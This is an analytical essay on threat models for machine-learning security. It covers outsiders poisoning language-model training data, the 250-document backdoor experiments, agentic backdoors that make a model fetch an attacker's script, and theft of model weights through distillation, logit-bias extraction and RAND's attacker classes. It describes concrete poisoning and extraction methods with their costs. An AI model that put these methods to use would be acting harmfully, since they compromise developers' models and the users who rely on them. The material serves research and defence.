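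In the survey, 36.5 percent of respondents allowed no queries, about 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8 percent reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the comparison required. Those attacks would also work where there is no limit, so they apply to more than that 4.8 percent.

The survey measured access but not whether an attack would succeed, so Grosse and colleagues go beyond their question when they call the 4.1 percent of models "vulnerable". They recruited through social media, professional forums and personal contacts, and most respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. Only some of the systems were image classifiers. The figures for outsiders also leave out employees and clients, who may have far more access.

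### Full knowledge as a test condition

Defenders of white-box testing reply that the test assumes full knowledge without predicting that a real attacker will have it. Carlini and colleagues deal only with white-box tests, because robustness against a white-box adversary implies robustness against a black-box one. A tester with gradients has the best chance of finding a failure first, and avoids the 10,000 queries. Attackers can also gain knowledge later. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1 percent of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it, compute an adversarial example on it and try that example on the finished product, because such examples often transfer between models.

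This is a good reply to Apruzzese and the survey, but it does not answer Gilmer's objection. Assuming that the attacker knows more enlarges the set S of strategies that a defence must withstand, but the ε limit shrinks S by excluding the strategies of the boxing pirates, the spammers and the person who knocks over the sign. The standard threat model therefore assumes an adversary who knows more than most real attackers but can do much less.

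Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit does not match real threats well. They defend it as an exercise, arguing that if a model fails against small changes, it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument is convincing if the realistic adversary has everything the standard one has and can also make larger changes. It is less convincing for an outsider with 50 queries and no copy of the model, who may never find the weakness that the white-box test exposed. The failed test shows that the model has a weakness, but the owner still has to work out who could exploit it.

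Protection also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, so an owner needs some idea of how often attacks will occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation of this kind for Adversarial Logit Pairing. The defended model made more errors on clean pictures and fewer on attacked ones, and was the better choice only if attackers who kept to the assumed limit were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. Another defended model in the comparison was not the best choice at any rate of attack. The 7.1 percent figure was calculated for a particular ten-step attack, and by the following year Hendrycks and Dietterich described Adversarial Logit Pairing as a defence that attackers had bypassed.

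## A language model's training data: who can write to it

An attacker can interfere with a language model during training, because its developer trains it on text that strangers wrote, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually change a picture after training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from billions or trillions of tokens that come mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant using much smaller sets of example answers and judgments about which answers are better. An attacker can poison the data at either stage, which threatens the goal of preventing outsiders from giving the finished model a behaviour they choose.

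### Who can write, and when

| Actor | What they can write | When | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Anything on their own pages | Before a crawler visits | Nothing about the recipe |
| Commenter | Text on a page that somebody else owns | Before a crawler visits | Nothing about the recipe |
| Buyer of an expired domain | New content at addresses that a dataset already lists | Between indexing and download | The published list of addresses |
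| Wiki editor | Almost any article, often only for minutes | Just before a snapshot | The snapshot schedule |
| Annotator | Example answers, labels and rankings | During post-training | The task instructions, which the employer supplies |
| User whose chats the developer reuses | Their half of the conversation, and ratings of the other half | Between one round of training and the next | Nothing about the recipe |
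| Staff | All of the data, and the filters | At any time | They already know the recipe |

Everyone in the table has some of what NIST calls training data control. Outsiders can attack without knowing the training recipe, which covers the model's architecture, the mix of sources and the stages of training. The attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) knew none of this, and the attack still worked.

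An outsider's main difficulty is getting text into the training data. A crawler has to visit the page, and the developer's filters have to keep the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public comment sections and introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating whether planted text survives crawling and filtering. The paper concludes that text from third parties is a possible route into pretraining data. If so, using only reputable publishers offers limited protection, since a reputable newspaper's page may carry a stranger's comment.

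Similar doubts apply to post-training. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) objects that earlier studies mostly put planted samples straight into the training set, whereas many developers first select samples for quality and screen them for harmful content. It adds that samples can look harmless and still weaken a model's safeguards. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often get post-training data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical this is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes post-training as both a defence and a target.

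Staff can change everything, including the filters, so a threat model for outsiders has to place staff inside the trust boundary. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) does this by explicitly assuming that everyone who maintains, compiles or downloads a dataset is honest.

### Pages that change after indexing

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker controls part of the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker with little skill or money could gain that control. Their first method targets image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures, so each user downloads them from the original sites, perhaps years after the list was made.

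In the meantime, some of the sites' owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone may buy them. The buyer decides what the old addresses return, so everyone who later downloads the dataset receives the buyer's pictures under the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. The buyer cannot alter the captions or add addresses to the list, but can use the captions to choose which domains to buy.

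At July 2023 prices, someone could have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of captioned pictures, for less than $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. The price of controlling a share of a language model's training text may be quite different.

A much smaller share was enough to do damage. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a picture of their choice as they intended in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

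They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each one with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told Fast Company Middle East that finding the domains and preparing the material would probably take more work than the result was worth. He could be right despite the low price, which doesn't include the attacker's labour or show whether anyone has a motive. But the price is low enough that a lack of money will not stop anyone who has one.

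### Edits timed to a snapshot

A wiki editor, like the owner of a domain, can put text into training data, even though other editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a bad edit that is present when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot for good. English Wikipedia took its snapshots on fixed days and went through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes.

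They estimated from 18 months of past edits that about 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the two, they put the share of English articles that well-timed edits could poison at 6.5 percent. Articles in 22 of the 35 other languages they analysed were easier to poison than English ones. They made no edits themselves and expect that limits on editing and bans on accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Souly and colleagues estimate that this 6.5 percent amounts to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training set for language models.

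The editor's change stays on the live site for only a few minutes, but an editor who knows the snapshot schedule can time the change so that the snapshot preserves it permanently. A threat model that covered only how long a bad edit survives on the live site would leave out this attack.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a language model. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes good use of a computing budget. The training sets therefore ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and twice that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.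 They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger string, and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable each token is, by more than 50. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

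They found the same pattern for other behaviours. Using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 percent, and success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages in the same way, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 percent success, whether the whole fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

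The number of examples needed still depends on how the model is trained. In one fine-tuning experiment, the number needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was cut to a sixteenth. Developers therefore should not treat 250 as a safety threshold, especially since no pretraining run used a number between 100 and 250.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters. *Gaperon* (2025) reports on a family of French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters, whose makers planted two language-switching triggers. The two larger models responded to the triggers more than 98 percent of the time, but each trigger was planted with 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times the 250 documents used in the experiments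 on smaller models. *Gaperon* shows that backdoors work in larger models, but it does not test whether 250 documents would be enough.

### Percentage or count

Earlier experiments had mostly given the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. A threat model can state the same constraint as a number of documents, and the choice can reverse the verdict. If the training set has D tokens, the attacker may write a share q of them, and a poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, which was the average for Souly and colleagues, then the attacker may plant

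*k = q × D ÷ 1,680 documents.*

| | 600-million model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents in 0.1 percent | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents in 0.001 percent | about 71 | about 1,550 |
| 250 documents as a share | 0.0035 percent | 0.00016 percent |

Keeping hostile text below 0.001 percent of the training data does not guarantee that a model will have no such backdoor. For the large model, this limit allows about 1,550 hostile documents, six times as many as the attack needed. For the small model, it allows 71, fewer than the 100 that failed, so the experiments give no reason to doubt that the limit is enough. The limit allows 250 documents, enough for the attack, once the training set reaches 42 billion tokens.

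The choice also changes how hard the attack looks. If an attacker needed to supply 0.1 percent of the training data, attacking the large model would take about 148,000 more documents than attacking the small one. If 250 documents are enough, the work is the same for both, and the larger training set draws on more pages where someone could place them.

A percentage remains the better unit for some promises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far a model's general quality falls when somebody corrupts a share ε of its training tokens. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, which approximately followed a power law:

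*Δ(ε) ≈ C × εᵃ.*

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, the exponent a would generally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suspect that rare examples are responsible, because a learner that learns more from rare but useful examples also learns more from the poison. They did not test backdoors, but together with the 250-document result, their work suggests that an owner should limit the share of bad text to protect general quality and limit the number of hostile documents to guard against a backdoor.

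### What later training removes

The post-training that a developer does before releasing a model may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training. In an appendix, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on questions asked in German and answered in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. That result is encouraging, but the examples discouraged exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples that well.

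Hu and colleagues cite these backdoors as surviving post-training, but Souly and colleagues did not find that. The experiments by Hu and colleagues are better evidence of survival. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poison, then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. Post-training used clean data and had three stages: imitation of example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

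One trigger was any file path containing a target company's name, which an employee there might type in an ordinary request. The 4-billion-parameter model's attack rate with this trigger was 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 percent after the last. The smaller models' rates after the last stage were 51.9 and 13.1 percent. The other trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and the largest model's attack rate with it reached only 10.5 percent. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

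These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a rate of 92.7 percent would mean that each attempt succeeded about 8 percent of the time. That is still far too high for an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, and the success rate fell to 1.4 percent. The exact figures are unreliable, because this was a single run and another run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8 percent. But the effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, which used a tenth as many poisoned documents, and this suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters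 for this kind of backdoor.

Other work from 2026 suggests that post-training only partly removes poisoned behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) starts with models containing a backdoor that succeeds 100 percent of the time. Imitation training by the developer reduced this rate to 8, 20 and 7 percent in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, but reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce it further. For a backdoor designed to last, the final rates were 22, 76 and 36 percent. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), training on pairs of better and worse solutions weakened an attack on a 3-billion-parameter model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model became worse at its legitimate tasks. A security contract should therefore not rely on post-training to make poisoned data safe, at least until somebody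 has tested it against the behaviour in question.

### Accidents in the same data

Training data can also have faults that no attacker caused. Annotators mislabel examples because they are tired or the instructions are unclear. Crawlers collect the same article from dozens of sites that copy each other. Parsers, the programs that extract text from web pages and files, lose minus signs, merge columns or turn accented letters into nonsense. Pages change after being indexed.

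Carlini and colleagues measured the last of these. They compared the original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Site owners often resize, crop and re-encode pictures. In LAION-400M, roughly 175 million pictures had measurably changed within about five months of its release, and none of the domains Carlini and colleagues examined looked malicious.

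They also note that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, while a tiny amount of chosen noise can cause a specific error. Random mistakes partly cancel out. This difference affects how a developer should inspect the data. Suppose 5 percent of 100,000 fine-tuning examples have wrong labels, and an inspector reads 1,000 of them at random. The inspector will find about 50 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate well. If a hostile annotator has also planted 90 examples, enough for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the chance that the inspector sees none of them is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent. An inspector who does see one may take it for another honest mistake.

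Some accidental errors repeat, however. A faulty parser could leave the same odd marker, followed by garbage, on several hundred pages of a large site. These pages would closely resemble the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment, so a model might acquire the backdoor although nobody intended it. This is an inference from the experiment's design, since the experiment did not include accidental errors. A planted document could also appear in the training data many times if other sites copy it. Souly and colleagues used different random tokens in each document, so their results don't show whether ten copies of one document have as much effect as ten different ones.

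### Defences for both, and for one

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash with each address, a user can discard every picture that no longer matches, whether a new owner has replaced it or the old owner has merely resized it. In Conceptual Captions, the user would have discarded 1.8 million pictures that were still online, most of them presumably harmless. Hashes protect against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures, but not against material that was already bad when the maintainer indexed it, whether because of a hostile publisher or an annotator's mistake.

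Provenance records cover more cases. They show where each document came from, when a crawler fetched it, and which version of which program processed it. A developer can use them to remove everything from a domain that has changed hands, or everything that a faulty parser processed, but only once somebody knows which source is bad. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. They doubt that filters will be enough, because poison that stated its rule in ordinary prose worked better than poison that imitated conversations, and it is also harder to spot.

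For wikis, Carlini and colleagues propose holding back each snapshot and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. The wait would also give editors time to correct honest mistakes. Their other proposal, copying the articles in random order, helps only against someone who times their edits, because an honest mistake is equally likely to enter the snapshot in any order.

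Some defences work only against accidents. Inspecting a random sample gives an estimate of the rate of accidental labelling errors but can easily miss a few dozen planted examples. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture, so checking pictures against it would keep many that a cryptographic hash check rejects. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash.

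After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, and the most widely used download program gained an option to check them. Hashes help only if the download program checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

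## A proprietary model: from public queries to stolen weights

Unlike a poisoner, a thief copies a model without changing it. Developers who sell access to a language model over the internet keep its parameters, usually called weights, on their own servers, and want to promise that outsiders will not obtain the model. A copy would be very valuable. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has a model's weights can run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

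The promise is vague until the developer defines "obtain". Researchers who study model stealing distinguish fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original for every input, from accuracy, where it performs as well as the original at some kind of work, such as programming. An outsider may achieve either without seeing the weights. A developer could therefore keep the weights secret and still lose customers to a rival that trained a model on the original's answers.

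### Grades of access

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats access to the model as something an attacker has to gain. An attacker may query the model through its programming interface (API), use a product that contains the model, alter the physical surroundings the model gets its data from, or have full white-box access. MITRE labels the first two "realized", meaning that real attackers have used them, and the other two "demonstrated".

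These categories are too coarse for a promise about theft. An API that returns only text and one that also returns probabilities both count as API access, though the difference can decide whether an attack works. Physical access in this part of the catalogue means the street in front of a camera and not the room where the servers are. A finer ladder looks like this:

| Access | Who might have it | What it offers a thief |
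|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Anyone with an account | Examples for training another model |
| Token probabilities | Customers of some APIs | Measurements of the model's last layer |
| Fine-tuning | Business customers | Control over a private copy, whose weights stay with the developer |
| Employee account | Staff, or someone with a stolen password | Code, documents and perhaps the weights |
| Servers | Administrators and intruders | The files that hold the weights |
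| Physical hardware | Technicians, burglars, soldiers | Storage, memory and the signals that machines give off |

A higher level of access does not always include the levels below it. A technician who can remove a disk may be unable to decrypt it, and a customer who can fine-tune a model may never see its output probabilities. NIST's list puts the first two rows under query access. An outsider without an account may still reach a model through somebody else's agent.

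MITRE notes that attackers can also use a stolen copy to prepare and test adversarial inputs where the developer is unlikely to notice. A promise that holds only against black-box adversaries therefore depends on nobody stealing the weights.

### Answers only: distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A competitor can distil someone else's model by buying its answers and training on them, which requires only the access an ordinary customer has.

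Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation attacks on its Claude models. It counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported the charge as an allegation, and it should be read as one. The figures below are Anthropic's.

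| Company named | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic attributes each campaign with "high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with that company's public product plans. This would be good evidence, but the statement only describes it, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the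 companies it names, and uses the statement to argue for chip export controls.

The counts measure how much the accounts collected, not how much any model improved. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Sixteen million exchanges make that possible but do not establish it. DeepSeek, the best known of the three laboratories, accounts for only about one percent of the exchanges.

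The campaigns show why limiting each account's usage does little against this adversary. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Nearly half of the MiniMax campaign's traffic moved to a new model within 24 hours of its release. The adversary in this threat model is persistent and adaptive, and its main constraint is how many accounts it can open before the developer links them.

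A single request rarely shows whether someone is trying to copy the model, since ordinary customers also ask for careful data analysis. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at one narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks, shares indicators with other companies, and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures can't strictly guarantee that nobody will train on the answers, because the developer sells them to strangers. The most it can promise is to make large-scale collection slow, expensive and likely to be noticed.

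### Token probabilities: the shape of the scores

Until 2024, some customers could learn exact facts about a proprietary model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) assumed an adversary with API access and no knowledge of the parameters. The adversary could learn only from the prompts and the API's responses, and could not use side channels, such as inferring the model's size from its response time.

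Their attack uses the last step of a language model's computation. For each prompt p, the model first produces a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is its hidden width. The last layer is a table of weights W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. It turns the list into a score for every token:

*scores = W × g(p).*

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot vary freely. For example, a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three words reduces each prompt to two numbers, a and b, and its last layer might give the three words the scores a, b and a + b. One prompt might produce the scores 3, 1 and 4, and another 2, 5 and 7. Plotted as points in three-dimensional space, the triples all lie on one plane, and someone who collects enough of them can tell that the model computes each triple from only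 two numbers.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, which are the figures for the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family, each prompt yields 32,000 scores. Once an observer has 4,096 independent lists of scores, every further list is a weighted sum of those. Put the lists side by side as the columns of a table Q, and the corresponding values of g(p) as the columns of a table H. Then

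*Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h,*

where the rank is the largest number of columns none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts, the rank of Q equals the width exactly.

Computers round their numbers, so in practice no list is an exact combination of the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each additional dimension contributed to the scores and looked for a sudden drop. In a version of the open model Pythia with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For five of the six open models they tested, the estimate was within about one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

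The same lists reveal most of the information about the last layer. The attacker recovers W × G, where G is an unknown table with h rows and h columns. The result is like a map that shows where everything lies in relation to everything else, but not which way is north.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models as they were on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed every width they found and asked them not to publish two of the widths.

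| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layers of ada and babbage, checked them against the real weights, and deleted the data. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of extraction, to keep the weights secure.

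The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, parameters, roughly 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4 percent. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last one. They left open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does. Distillation looks like the larger commercial threat on the evidence of 2026, since it targets the capabilities customers pay for. The extraction attack matters mainly as a counterexample to the assumption that a customer of a commercial language model could learn nothing exact about its weights.

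### What one interface feature was worth

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias feature let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep the model to a fixed set of words. Together, these features let a customer recover the full list by raising each token's score enough to bring it into the top five, reading its probability, and correcting for the known increase.

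With both features, each query revealed about four scores. The attack still worked if an API offered the bias but no probabilities, though it cost about ten times as much. Extracting the last layer of ada would then have cost about $40 instead of $4, which is still too little to deter an attacker. None of the paper's attacks works without the bias, so removing this feature excludes them all from the adversary's set S, even though the model and the adversary's knowledge and budget stay the same.

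After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped customers from requesting probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. However, removing logit bias also affects customers who had legitimate uses for it. Carlini and colleagues also warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted control over randomness, might leak the same information.

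One alternative defence is to limit the number of biased queries for each prompt to just below what the attack needs. But the attack needs more queries for a wider model, so anyone who discovered the limit would learn something about the model's width. Another defence is to pad the last layer with extra dimensions of random noise, so that an attacker measures the wrong width. When the researchers did this to GPT-2 Small, its width appeared to be 1,024.

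Another team independently found the same weakness at about the same time. This is some reason to think an attacker could have found it too, and that an API's threat model should list every value the API returns and every setting it accepts.

### From fine-tuning to the data centre

A fine-tuning customer can influence a model as well as access it. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains a private copy on them but never gives the customer its weights. Carlini and colleagues suggest that someone who could measure the last layer before and after fine-tuning might infer how the developer's fine-tuning works. The risk is greater when the starting model is public. An earlier attack, which they cite, extracted the private final layer of an otherwise public model.

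An employee account may put the weights file itself within reach, depending on what the account allows. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require permission to read all its weights, so a company can let staff use them through an interface that resists copying. An intruder who tricks an employee out of a password then gets only that interface, and must raise the account's privileges to reach the file.

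Model weights are hard to steal from a company's servers over the network because the files are so large. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and copying out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, it takes about three months. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Among other forms of physical access, RAND lists stray electromagnetic signals, planted devices, armed break-ins and military takeover. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

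### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks into five classes of operation by the resources behind them. Each class includes the abilities of the one before it and has a corresponding security level. Security Level 3, for example, is the protection a company needs against operations of the third class.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | Level |
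|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or inside access | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, sensitive access | SL3 |
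| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | SL5 |

The study lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights and rates, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method is for each class of attacker. It assigns each security measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method that the measure counters. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company that stops at Security Level 3 has chosen not to defend against those eight.

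The ratings are rounded summaries of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff from AI companies and government. They agreed more about criminals than about states, and agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The list includes model extraction and distillation, whose feasibility most of the experts considered very uncertain in 2024. If Anthropic's account is right, the feasibility of distillation has since become less uncertain.

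A rating describes a single operation, but the most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts on the same company would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A state would spread its operations over many targets, so the real risk to one company is lower, but a security level should still specify a number of attempts because the risk grows with each one. RAND also notes that one more attack costs a state that already owns the tools much less than developing them did, so the budgets are not the price of each attack.

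RAND's single scale works poorly for insiders. It puts a disgruntled researcher with no money in the same class as ten professionals with a million dollars, because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND acknowledges that the defenses against the two overlap only in part. A company could meet the class's requirements against intruders and still let one researcher copy everything, so its threat model should list the insider separately and describe the influence, knowledge and access that the person's actual job provides.

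Attackers can also steal the methods and know-how behind a model, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scheme to cover them. In language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a stolen idea could save a competitor years. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some fit into a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing traffic can't stop. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that fewer people know the whole.

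### The actors a developer excludes

Some developers publish frameworks that match a model's protections to its abilities. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the versions in force until early 2026, one aim of the ASL-3 standards, which were for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, was what Anthropic called "protecting model weights from theft".

The security standard covered state-sponsored programmes that attack widely with known techniques. It excluded programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with new methods or through a compromised employee, and roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Among insiders, the earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. In May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. On RAND's scale,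 the standard covered roughly the first three classes of attacker, except for the most capable insiders in the third.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the danger depends on all developers, and one that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also said that strong protection against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. That remark concerns misuse, not theft, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about secrets, where the two highest levels may require government help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with outside review, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. The 2025 exclusions may therefore no longer apply,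 and a current model's risk report is the better source on which thieves it is safe from.

Stating an exclusion makes a security claim testable, as the ε limit does for image classifiers, and lets customers and governments see which threats remain. Anthropic justified its exclusion by saying it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm, presumably because a state with that much skill has other means.

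The obvious objection is that the excluded actors are the most likely thieves. A state intelligence service has the money, patience and motive, and the experts RAND consulted singled out insiders as a major source of risk. In its account of the distillation campaigns, Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could pass stolen capabilities to their countries' armed forces. An assurance that excludes the actors most able to break it would be of little use to a government worried about them.

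The public record gives this objection only limited support. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In both, the leak came from someone who had received the model legitimately, and no spy service appears to have been involved. But this record is biased. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known leaks show that ordinary recipients are a danger, but they don't show how often states succeed.

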